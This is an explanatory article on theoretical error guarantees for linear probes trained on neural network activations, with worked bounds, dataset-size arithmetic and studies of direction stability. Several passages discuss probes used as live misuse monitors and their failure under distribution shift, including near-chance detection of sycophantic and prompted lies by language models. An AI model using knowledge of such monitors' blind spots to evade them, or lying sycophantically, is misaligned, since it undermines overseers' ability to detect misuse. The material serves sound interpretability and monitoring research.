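# Theoretical guarantees for linear probes on neural network hidden layers

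## What a linear probe is and what a guarantee must cover

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether some property can be read from them. The network stays frozen during this training. Researchers use probes to study what networks compute, and AI companies have begun to use them to monitor deployed models for signs of misuse. Both uses rely on drawing conclusions about the network from a probe's accuracy, and existing theory shows when parts of that inference hold.

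A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another using weighted sums and a simple non-linear function. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For an input x, a hidden layer produces a vector h(x) of d numbers, called its activations or representation. A single number in that vector may not mean anything on its own. The probe uses a weighted sum of all d numbers to predict the concept, which is the property that the labels record.

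A guarantee here is a theorem that a probe fitted to n labelled examples has at most a stated error, with at least a stated probability, if the data and the activations satisfy certain assumptions. The theorems differ a good deal in their assumptions, and also in which error they bound.

### The probing procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and picks a layer with 4,096 activations, as in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The researcher collects activations from that layer, labels them, fits a linear function and tests it on held-out data.

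Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled about 1,200 statements, half of them true, for each of four types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional). They ran the statements through several models and saved the activations. A language model produces a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they averaged the vectors over each statement. They then fitted the probe on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set.

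The fitted function is f(x) = w·h(x) + b, where w holds one weight per activation in h(x) and b is an offset. The points where f equals zero form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line on a page, and the probe labels one side "true" and the other "false". The theory often uses logistic regression or ridge regression to choose w and b. Logistic regression converts the score f into a probability and picks the values that make the observed labels most probable. Ridge regression minimises the squared difference between score and label, plus a penalty λ times the squared length of w, which discourages large weights.

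The max-margin classifier applies when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane has every positive example on one side and every negative on the other. Among all such hyperplanes, it picks the one whose nearest training example is farthest away, and that distance is the margin. An example's distance from the hyperplane is |f(x)| divided by the length of w. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point (3, 4) has a score of 20 and w has length 5, so the point lies 4 units from the hyperplane. Doubling every activation would double the margin without making the concept any easier to read, so a margin is informative only relative to the size of the activations.

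All three fits are convex problems, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. If a probe performs poorly, the cause is therefore probably the activations or the data.

The test on held-out data assumes independent sampling, meaning that every example comes from the same population and drawing one does not affect which others are drawn. Nearly every theorem about probes also assumes this, but probing datasets often violate it. Ying and colleagues had a language model write their statements in pairs, one true and one false, so 1,200 statements are not 1,200 independent draws. When sampling is independent, a held-out score is itself a modest guarantee. If a probe classifies 94% of 240 fresh statements correctly, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. But the score applies only to one trained probe and statements from one source. A researcher cannot use it to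 decide in advance how many labels to collect, or to find out why a probe did poorly.

### From diagnostic tool to monitor

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general probing method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, then proposed linear classifiers as a general tool for studying any layer, and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once.

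Alain and Bengio attached linear probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict the image's class. The error on validation images fell almost monotonically, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so they attribute the drop to later layers arranging the information in a form from which a weighted sum can extract the class. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a concept is, and every linear probe can fail on a concept that is fully present in the layer.

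A more powerful classifier would find more than a linear probe, but it might have learned some of that itself rather than read it from the hidden layer. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomised labels that they could fit only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, whereas non-linear probes often did well on both.

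Researchers began probing for truthfulness in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's hidden activations to predict whether a statement was true, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presented evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly.

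Probes were later deployed in live systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a probe on the model's activations that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and sends suspicious cases to a second classifier. Not all of these monitors are linear, so the theory of linear probes covers only the simplest of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues judged a linear probe a viable first stage for such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), but Alfano, Stein and colleagues replaced the linear readout in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) with a small recurrent network that also takes earlier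 tokens into account.

Using a probe for monitoring also requires a stronger guarantee than using it to compare layers. An analyst comparing layers mostly needs to rank them correctly, whereas a monitor's operator needs a fixed threshold to keep working on unlabelled traffic.

### Four questions in one accuracy figure

According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues (2024) predicted the truth of unambiguous test statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some pre-processing and projection. A single accuracy figure like this does not separate four questions: whether the layer contains a good linear readout (approximation), whether n examples suffice to find it (estimation), whether the fitted probe still works on other data (shift), and whether it reads the concept or something correlated with it (interpretation).

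Simple bookkeeping separates three of the four. Let A be the error rate of the best possible linear probe on statements of the training kind, B the error rate of the fitted probe on the same kind of statements, and C its error rate where it is put to work. Then

C = A + (B − A) + (C − B).

The terms stand for approximation, estimation and shift, and the estimation term is the excess risk. If A is 4%, B is 10% and C is 45%, the layer accounts for 4 points of the error of the probe in use, the shortage of labels for 6 and the change of data for 35. The researcher's held-out test measures only B. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) uses a finer split of the same type, with additional terms for the network's architecture and its training data.

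No term in the sum measures whether an interpretation of the probe is correct, because every error rate counts only disagreements with the labels. A probe can match the labels by relying on something other than the property they describe.

#### Approximation

Suppose the 4,096-dimensional layer records two facts about statements on cities. One direction is positive when the city is in the country named and negative when it is not. Another is positive for plain statements and negative for those that contain "not". The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" then sit at opposite corners of a square, and the false statements "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in France" sit at the other two. No straight line separates the true pair from the false pair, and if the four kinds are equally common, the best line gets 75% right. Even a million labels would not improve on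 that, although the two values together determine whether a statement is true.

Whether a good readout exists can also depend on how long the network has trained. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer toy model that first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly. A linear truthfulness probe on an early version would have failed however many training examples it had. A layer may also store more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition), which limits how accurately a linear function can recover each one.

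If a fitted probe scores well on held-out data, then a good linear probe exists, up to sampling error, because the best linear probe does at least as well as the fitted one. A low score doesn't rule out a good linear probe, since estimation may have failed to find it.

#### Estimation

A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With 1,200 training statements it has to satisfy only 1,200 conditions, so it can fit any labels unless some activation vectors are exact combinations of others. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe could reach 100% accuracy on the training set but would get about 50% on new statements. Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements become meaningless when this happens. Even with correct labels and a direction that does separate true statements from false ones, the fit may settle on one of the many other directions that separate the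 training set equally well.

Dubois and colleagues compare linear probes on two image networks, SwAV and MSN. With all the ImageNet labels, the SwAV probe reached 76% accuracy and the MSN probe 74%. With three labelled images per class, they reached 37% and 63%. SwAV has the better linear readout, but MSN's is easier to learn from few labels, so the ranking depends on the number of labels. Across the 169 networks they analysed, error from the probe's finite training set has become the largest component of error for the best recent models.

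How hard a readout is to find depends partly on the shape of the cloud of activation vectors, which the covariance matrix describes. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of activation i's deviation from its mean and activation j's deviation from its mean, so the diagonal holds the variances. For 4,096 activations, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretch factor is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the activations along that direction. A two-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has a standard deviation of 10 along its long axis and 1 along its short axis. Its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 100.

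Real activations are much more lopsided than this. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a layer of 8,192. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, changing the probe's weight in that direction barely changes any score, so the training data do little to constrain that weight. Two probes can therefore have quite different weight vectors and still classify almost alike. Ying and colleagues used the angle between two probes to predict how well one would work on the other's data. The ordinary angle explained 56% of the variation, while an angle that discounts low-variance directions explained 98%.

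The problem is worse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A covariance matrix computed from 1,200 statements has at most 1,199 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so its condition number is infinite and any method that needs its inverse fails. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a positive constant to every eigenvalue. If the constant is 1, eigenvalues of 100 and 0 become 101 and 1.

#### Shift

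Even a well-estimated probe that tracks truth can fail on new data. Suppose that in a long conversation every activation vector shifts by the same amount, which raises all the probe's scores. True statements still score higher than false ones, but if every score is now above the old threshold, the probe labels every statement true, and its accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%.

AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, would miss this failure because it ignores the threshold. Ying and colleagues found a worse failure, in which the ranking was also close to random. Their probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. It fell to about 0.55, against 0.5 for guessing, on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user, and on lies that a prompt had invited. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B,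 whose layers are also 4,096 wide, probes trained on other types of truth reached 0.59 on sycophancy. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so the layer contained a direction that worked across the domains, but training on the narrower sets had not produced it.

#### Interpretation

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on word fragments and short phrases from the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark, without using a model's activations. These classifiers reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They could do so because the wording of the numbers predicts the answer. For example, a claim that ninety-something is the larger number is usually true. A probe on such statements could therefore have a near-perfect readout, enough examples and stable results on every new comparison of numbers, and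 still respond only to wording.

Transfer to another kind of statement is more informative. Garg tested the text classifier from the number statements on Spanish–English translations, where its score fell to 0.49, whereas the published probes reached 0.97. That is good evidence against wording as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out other properties that accompany truth, such as plausibility. The *likely* dataset, which *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses to train probes, contains non-factual text labeled by whether the model assigns it high probability.

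Problems of shift and problems of interpretation can be hard to tell apart. Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truthfulness probes failed on negated statements. In the cities example, a probe trained only on statements without negation would learn the direction for "city and country belong together", score 100% on those statements, and then misclassify every statement containing "not". This counts as a loss from shift, but it happens because the probe never detected truth, and no error rate measured without negated statements would have revealed that.

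Probe accuracy also doesn't support the stronger claim that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately, without involving the model's own task. Ying and colleagues tested whether the model uses their truth directions by pushing activations along them while it answered questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The direction that classified well across all domains slightly worsened performance, so it may be good for detecting truth but contribute little to the model's output.

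## Bounds that hold for any representation

Statistical learning theory has general results on how many labelled examples a classifier needs. They treat the activations h(x) as an arbitrary list of d numbers, so they apply to every layer of every network, trained or untrained. Some bound the excess risk, and others bound the gap between a probe's training error and its true error. Most are too loose to help a researcher decide how many labels to collect, because they have to cover the worst case.

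Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to use one of these results to choose the size of a probing dataset. Datasets at the time ranged from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000, and researchers had no quantitative method for choosing a size. The paper's recommended sizes look attainable only because of an error in counting the possible probes.

### Uniform convergence and the pilot-study recipe

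A probe's training error tends to underestimate its true error, because the fitting procedure picked that probe for doing well on the training examples. A uniform convergence argument bounds the gap between the two errors for all possible probes at once, so the bound also holds for the one the procedure picks.

If a probe is fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its error rate on n independent examples differs from its true error rate by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). If there are |F| possible probes, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most 2|F|·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives t = √(ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n)).

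Now compare the probe with the fewest training errors to the best possible probe. The selected probe's true error is at most t above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best probe's training error, which in turn is at most t above the best probe's true error. The two gaps add up, so with probability at least 1 − δ

excess risk ≤ √(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n).

With 1,000 possible probes, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.046. It applies only to a probe that minimises the number of training errors. Logistic regression minimises a different loss, so it is guaranteed to meet this condition only when it classifies every training example correctly.

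Zhu and colleagues built their recipe on this formula. A researcher comparing two set-ups, such as two language models probed for the same property, first measures their difference in accuracy in a small pilot study. The researcher then sets the largest tolerable excess risk to half that difference and solves the formula for n, the size of the training set. If both fitted probes are within half the difference of their best possible accuracy, they rank in the same order as the best possible probes. When the pilot difference is tiny, say half a percentage point, the two set-ups may not differ at all, in which case more data will not help.

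### Counting the probes

The formula requires a value for |F|, the number of possible probes. A linear probe on D activations has D + 1 adjustable numbers, and a computer typically stores each as a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values. Zhu and colleagues put |F| at 2³² × (D + 1). With D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the bound is 0.039. With the same D and δ, about 40,000 examples are enough for a bound of 0.05.

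But the number of possible probes is the product of the number of values each weight can take, so two weights with three possible values each give nine probes, not six. The correct count is 2³² raised to the power D + 1. Its natural logarithm is about 90,900, compared with about 30 for the published count. With the correct count, the bound at n = 65,536 is about 1.67, which is vacuous because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 73 million examples.

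*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a correct count of the same kind for text prompts. A prompt has L positions with T + 1 possible values each, so the logarithm of the number of prompts is L·ln(T + 1). For 20 positions and 50,000 values, this is only about 216. The class of prompts of this length is therefore far smaller than the class of linear probes on a wide layer.

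The error also hides how strongly the number of examples needed depends on dimension. Under the published count, going from 768 activations to 4,096 raises the requirement for a bound of 0.05 from about 38,000 examples to 40,000. Under the correct count, it rises from about 14 million to 73 million, roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Even if the weights were stored so imprecisely that each could take only two values, 4,096 activations would need about 2.3 million examples.

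### What the SentEval experiments still support

Zhu and colleagues tested their recommendations on SentEval, a collection of tasks for examining what sentence representations contain. The tasks included predicting a sentence's tense and detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They trained probes on subsets of different sizes and estimated how often a statistical test would detect the difference between two set-ups. They required this probability, called the test's power, to be at least 0.8.

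They used McNemar's test, which uses only the test sentences that exactly one of the two probes gets right. Suppose the first probe alone is right on 60 sentences and the second alone on 40. The statistic is (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. They estimated the test's power by repeatedly sampling the test data and recording the share of samples that gave a significant result.

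The table compares the recommendations from their smallest pilot studies, which used 64 test sentences, to the training-set sizes that gave sufficient power. The corrected figures use the same formula with the right count.

| Comparison | Pilot difference | Published recommendation | Corrected recommendation | Training examples at sufficient power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against a damaged BERT, swapped words | 0.131 | 22,263 | about 7.9 million | 1,024 |
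| BERT against GloVe, tense | 0.034 | 324,563 | about 116 million | 16,384 |
| Linear probe against a small neural network, swapped words | 0.022 | 801,472 | about 5.4 billion | not reached at about 65,600 |

BERT is a language model, and GloVe is a set of fixed word embeddings. The damaged BERT had 200 extra training steps on scrambled text.

The correction does not affect the power analysis, because the analysis uses only trained probes' predictions on test sentences and does not depend on the number of possible probes. It suggests that about a thousand training sentences can be enough to distinguish two clearly different representations, while subtler comparisons need many more. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the GloVe embeddings. They needed 1,024 test sentences to distinguish the noisy version from the original when the noise variance was 0.1, and up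 to 16,384 when it was 0.03.

The paper reports that the observed accuracies stayed within the theoretical margins, apart from one outlier. But those margins were calculated from the wrong count, so the result describes SentEval and doesn't support the theorem. A recommendation of 7.9 million sentences would also have been "sufficient", but about 7,700 times larger than necessary. An observed learning curve is a better guide for planning dataset size.

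### Dimension and random labels

Counting stored numbers is a crude way to measure a class of probes, because many different weight vectors classify every training example identically. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is based on labellings instead. It is the size of the largest set of points that hyperplanes can separate into positives and negatives in every possible way.

In d dimensions, linear probes with an offset have VC dimension d + 1. In the plane (d = 2), a line can split the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but no set of four points allows this. The same limit applies to any d + 2 points in d dimensions because, by Radon's theorem, they can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane can separate those groups. Once n exceeds d + 1, the number of ways linear probes can label n points therefore grows only like a power of n, instead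 of doubling with each new point.

*Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings* (2022) gives a version of the resulting error bound with explicit constants. For a probe with no training errors, the true error is at most

4·[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n,

where h is the VC dimension. With h = 4,097, n = 65,536 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.12, so it is still vacuous. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 2.7 million examples. That is far fewer than 73 million, though part of the improvement comes from assuming a perfect fit to the training data.

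Better proofs can remove the logarithm. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) cites a recent result that the max-margin classifier's error on separable data is at most of order d/n. No method that has to work on every distribution with a tiny margin can achieve a better rate. The dependence on dimension can disappear only if the data have some favourable property.

A related result shows that a perfect training score may mean little. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of n points in d dimensions a hyperplane can produce, assuming the points are in general position (no accidental alignments). Four such points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and a line can produce 14. If each label is decided by a fair coin toss, the probability that a hyperplane can separate the two classes is 100% up to n = d + 1 and exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1).

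In a wide layer, the probability that random labels are separable drops steeply around that point. With 4,096 activations, it is about 98% at 8,000 examples, 50% at 8,194 and 1% at 8,400. A probe that perfectly fits 5,000 labelled statements would therefore almost certainly have fit them with random labels too. Real activations may lie in a smaller subspace, in which case the dimension of that subspace replaces d. But even slight variation in the remaining directions restores the full d, because Cover's theorem counts separations with any margin, however small.

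### Margin

A wide separation is much harder to obtain by chance, and bounds that use the margin need not depend on d. Let R be the length of the longest activation vector and γ the margin. The bounds use the ratio R/γ because a margin is wide or narrow only relative to the scale of the activations.

The simplest explanation uses the Perceptron, a training algorithm from 1958. It starts with the weight vector w at zero and goes through the examples in turn. When it misclassifies a positive example, it adds that example's activation vector to w, and when it misclassifies a negative one, it subtracts the vector. Suppose a hyperplane through the origin, with unit normal u, separates the data with margin γ, and no activation vector is longer than R. Each correction increases w·u by at least γ, so after M corrections w·u is at least Mγ. Each correction also increases the squared length of w by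 at most R², so the length is at most R√M. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M is at most (R/γ)².

Examples that never triggered a correction had no effect on w, and the algorithm would have produced the same probe without them. So at most (R/γ)² examples determine the probe, and the rest act much like a test set that it has passed. Hanneke and Kontorovich turn this into a theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

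[(R/γ)² + ln(1/δ)] / n,

and the same bound holds for the max-margin classifier. The first bounds of this type, from 1999, contained an additional factor of ln²(n). The new rate is optimal up to the constant.

In a layer with 4,096 activations, the margin gives a better rate than the dimension when R/γ is below 64. The margin bound also correctly provides no guarantee for memorisation. Suppose n activation vectors all have length R and are perpendicular to each other, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. A hyperplane can separate them however the labels are assigned, but its margin is only R/√n. (R/γ)²/n is then 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

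Few probing datasets have a clean margin around every example. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the best possible rate, up to constants, when some training points fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Their proof extends an earlier one that also counts probes, but counts fewer of them. It projects the weights and activations into a random space of lower dimension and rounds the weights to a coarse grid. A wide margin absorbs the rounding errors, so the union bound only needs to cover the grid points. In the earlier proof, the logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly (R/γ)² times a logarithmic factor, which replaces the 32 bits for each of the d + 1 weights.

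Larsen and Schalburg leave the constant unspecified. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes for demographic attributes in language models and state a somewhat weaker bound with explicit constants. The true error exceeds a margin-based training loss by at most

2R/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where R is now the radius of a ball that encloses the activations. The training loss counts errors fully and correct examples inside the margin partially. For R/γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.09 at n = 65,536, which would be informative. At n = 1,200 it is about 0.69, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. The researcher must also fix the limit on the length of w, equivalent to 1/γ here, before seeing the data. Standard logistic regression penalises long weight vectors but sets no such limit.

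Hai and Li also prove that if the activations vary in only k directions, every fitting method has an excess risk of at least a constant times √(k/n) on some distribution with weakly separated classes. A low effective dimension therefore reduces estimation error but does not eliminate it.

### Testing the fitted probe

These bounds matter much less when the researcher has enough labels to set some aside for a test set. The probe is fixed before it is tested on new examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with no correction for the other probes that fitting could have produced. With 1,000 independent test examples, the measured error rate is within √(ln(2/0.05) / 2,000), or about 0.043, of the true one with 95% confidence. This margin does not depend on the number of activations, the fitting method or the training data.

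Even this is conservative for an accurate probe, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error rate of 50%, where sampling variation is largest. With 240 examples, it gives a margin of about 9 percentage points, while the usual approximation gives about 3 for a probe with 94% accuracy.

The margin grows if the researcher uses the test set to choose among probes. Suppose a model has 80 layers and the researcher fits a probe to each, tests them all on the same 1,000 examples and reports the best score. That score is probably partly luck. The finite-class argument now applies with |F| = 80, and the margin becomes √(ln(2 × 80/0.05) / 2,000), or about 0.064. Returning to 0.043 would take about 2,200 test examples. Trying ten token positions and ten penalty strengths at each layer makes 8,000 candidates and a margin of about 0.080. A researcher can avoid this increase by choosing the probe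 on a validation set and testing only that probe on fresh examples.

Cross-validation, in which every example serves as test data in turn, complicates the analysis because the probes share most of their training data. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise to measure its false-positive rate. When they treated five random re-splits of one dataset as independent repetitions, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% gave false positives in 22% to 37% of cases. Even without that mistake, the AUROC varied 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the formula for a single held-out set predicts, so they widened their threshold by a factor of 1.4.

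### Usable information and stability

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines how much information a given class of predictors can extract from the activations. This quantity is the lowest expected log loss that the class can achieve on the labels without seeing the activations, minus the lowest it can achieve with them. If the class contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If the class contains only linear predictors, the result measures how much a linear probe can learn about the concept.

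Processing can increase usable information, even though it can never increase ordinary information. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text, but most readers can use only the plain text. This definition of usable information is consistent with Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes do better on later layers.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from a sample if the class of predictors is not too rich. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, activations of length at most a, labels of size at most b and weights (including the offset) of length at most 1, the error is at most

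[(a + b)² + ln 2π] / √(4n) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The dimension does not appear. For a = b = 1, n = 65,536 and 95% confidence, the result is about 0.14, while the usable information in a balanced label of +1 or −1 is at most 0.5. That is a meaningful estimate. For a = 50 it is about 60, which is vacuous. Rescaling the activations to length 1 would fix the number but also shrink the scores that weights of length 1 can produce, so the scale of the activations matters here in much the same way as in the margin bounds.

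Another approach is to analyse the training procedure instead of the set of possible probes. A procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example barely changes the fitted probe's loss on any input. The probe's training error should then be close to its true error, because the probe cannot have relied much on any single example. For penalised fits such as ridge regression, a 2002 result bounds the expected gap between the two errors at order 1/(λn) when the loss is sufficiently well behaved, where n is the number of training examples and λ is the penalty strength. A stronger penalty therefore gives a tighter guarantee.

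Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute stability for the particular dataset and training run instead of deriving it from a formula. At each training step, their software updates an interval for each weight that is guaranteed to contain its value even if up to k of the examples had been replaced. It uses these intervals to calculate how much the loss could have changed. Another theorem extends the result from the observed dataset to others from the same source. At their default setting and 95% confidence, this extension multiplies the computed figure by about 3.9.

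Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on classifiers that detect hate speech from frozen embeddings of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, using 500 training examples. Their bounds were far tighter than earlier mathematically valid ones. Each classifier had a hidden layer of 16 units, so these were not linear probes. Linear probes should be an easier case, because the intervals widen with depth. The main theorem bounds the gap between training and true loss only on average over possible training sets. For a particular trained probe, the paper gives a much looser bound, which multiplies a worst-case change in loss by about 56 at n = 500 and 95% confidence.

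### Independence and the best linear probe

These bounds make no assumptions about how the network arranges its activations, but nearly all of them require independent draws from one distribution. The two statements in a matched true-false pair are not independent of each other. If the pairs are independent, the researcher can treat each pair as one draw. A test set of 1,000 statements then counts as 500 draws, and the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.043 to 0.061. The researcher must also keep each pair together when splitting the data. Hai and Li did this and also kept sentences with the same context on the same side of a split.

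No similar adjustment exists for distribution shift, so the bounds do not cover it. They also take the labels as given, and researchers need other checks, such as control tasks, to support an interpretation.

The bounds also leave out the error rate of the best linear probe, which more labels cannot reduce but more activations can, in principle. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) includes a short proof that combining two sets of activations never makes the best linear probe worse, because the probe can give one of them zero weight. The proof does not cover the fitted probe. Joining two layers of 4,096 activations also raises the number of examples at which half of all random labellings are linearly separable, from 8,194 to 16,386.

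Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, ask how many dimensions a freely designed representation needs for every concept in a class to have a linear readout with average error at most ε. Allowing small errors and some randomness in the representation can greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. For one class of concepts on m-bit inputs, on the order of m⁴/ε dimensions are enough, whereas perfect readouts need a number that grows exponentially in a power of m. A layer can therefore support accurate probes for many concepts without making any of them perfectly separable. Whether a particular network has learned such a representation depends on its training, which none of these bounds take into account.

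## Ill-conditioned activations and the eigengap condition

General learning bounds do not depend on how unevenly a layer's activations vary. Exact formulas for least-squares regression show the effect of this unevenness. A large condition number does not make the fitted probe predict worse, but it can leave the probe's direction almost undetermined. This matters to researchers who use the direction itself, for example to compare concepts or steer a model.

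### Prediction error and weight error

Suppose each label is a linear function of the activations plus noise of variance s², and the activations are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Least squares is ridge regression without the penalty. For n examples and d activations, the expected excess risk is

s²d / (n − d − 1),

and the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the best weights is

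s² tr(Σ⁻¹) / (n − d − 1),

where tr(Σ⁻¹) is the sum of the reciprocals of Σ's eigenvalues.

Both formulas follow from the covariance of the weight errors over training sets, which is s²Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). An error in the weights affects predictions only to the extent that the activations vary in the direction of the error, so the excess risk is the trace of this matrix multiplied by Σ. Since ΣΣ⁻¹ is the identity matrix, whose trace is d, the excess risk does not depend on the activation covariance Σ. To see this more simply, suppose one activation becomes ten times larger on every input. Least squares then makes its weight ten times smaller, and every prediction stays the same.

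Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that Gaussian activations are close to the easiest case. For any distribution of activations, no fitting method can guarantee an expected excess risk below s²d/(n − d + 1) for all true weights. With 4,096 activations and 8,193 examples, the Gaussian formula gives an excess risk equal to the noise variance s², and the lower bound is 0.05% smaller. Reducing the excess risk to a tenth of s² takes about 45,000 examples.

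If the activations fall on some hyperplane with positive probability, the worst-case expected risk is infinite, because the whole sample may lie on that hyperplane and give no information about the remaining direction. A ReLU neuron, which replaces negative values with zero, produces such a distribution whenever it outputs zero on some share of inputs.

If two directions have variances 100 and 0.01, giving a condition number of 10,000, and s² = 1 and n − d − 1 = 1,000, then the expected excess risk is 0.002, which is negligible next to the noise. The standard error is about 0.003 for the weight on the strong direction and about 0.32 for the weight on the weak direction. If both true weights are 0.1, the true direction lies at 45 degrees to the strong axis. Raising the weak weight by one standard error turns the fitted direction to 76 degrees, and lowering it by one turns the direction to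 −65 degrees. The two resulting probes have nearly the same accuracy, but a researcher comparing their directions would conclude that they detect different things.

The poorly estimated weight can also increase the excess risk when the data change. If the variance along the weak direction rises from 0.01 to 1 in deployment, that direction's contribution to the risk rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Changes to the activations harm a probe less when they are larger along directions where the activations already vary more. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the rounding differences from running a language model with a different batch size or numerical precision. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activation vectors by about 1% of their length. But across 1,392 comparisons on prompts, the accuracy of linear and non-linear probes never changed by more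 than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed. The rounding noise was generally larger along high-variance directions, so poorly estimated weights on low-variance directions had little noise to amplify.

### Unstable directions in practice

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a puzzle-solving network and reports that, on mazes, several probes were 77.8% to 84.9% accurate but had unstable directions.

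*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares directions for 150 probes on two language models. It multiplies each probe's weight vector by the covariance matrix to obtain an "activation pattern", which shrinks the weights on directions where the activations barely vary. The pattern nearly matched the difference between the class means (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the weight vector and the pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, and the weight vector varied more with the choice of training questions. Some of this discrepancy would remain even with unlimited data, because a good probe also uses some activations to cancel noise in others.

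Researchers can check whether a probe's direction is stable by resampling its training data. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral categories on 32 sentence pairs each, in layers with 2,048 activations. To test each probe, Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, refit the probe each time, and compared the new direction with the original. A probe counted as stable if the average cosine was above 0.8.

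That threshold is lenient because all the resamples reuse the same 32 pairs. For a difference-in-means direction in a high-dimensional layer, the expected cosine between the original and a resampled direction is already about 0.71 when the pair differences are pure noise and therefore nearly perpendicular to each other. If there is a real signal, a resampling cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.66 with the true direction. Logistic probes will give somewhat different numbers, but they also reuse the examples. Fitting probes to two separate halves of the data avoids the problem.

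More data stabilises the direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. It proves that, with the concept examples fixed, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows. Experiments on image, text, tabular and multimodal models were consistent with this rate, and normalising the activations or changing the regularisation mostly altered the constant. The theorem describes variation around a limit that depends on the chosen concept examples, so a stable direction may still be wrong.

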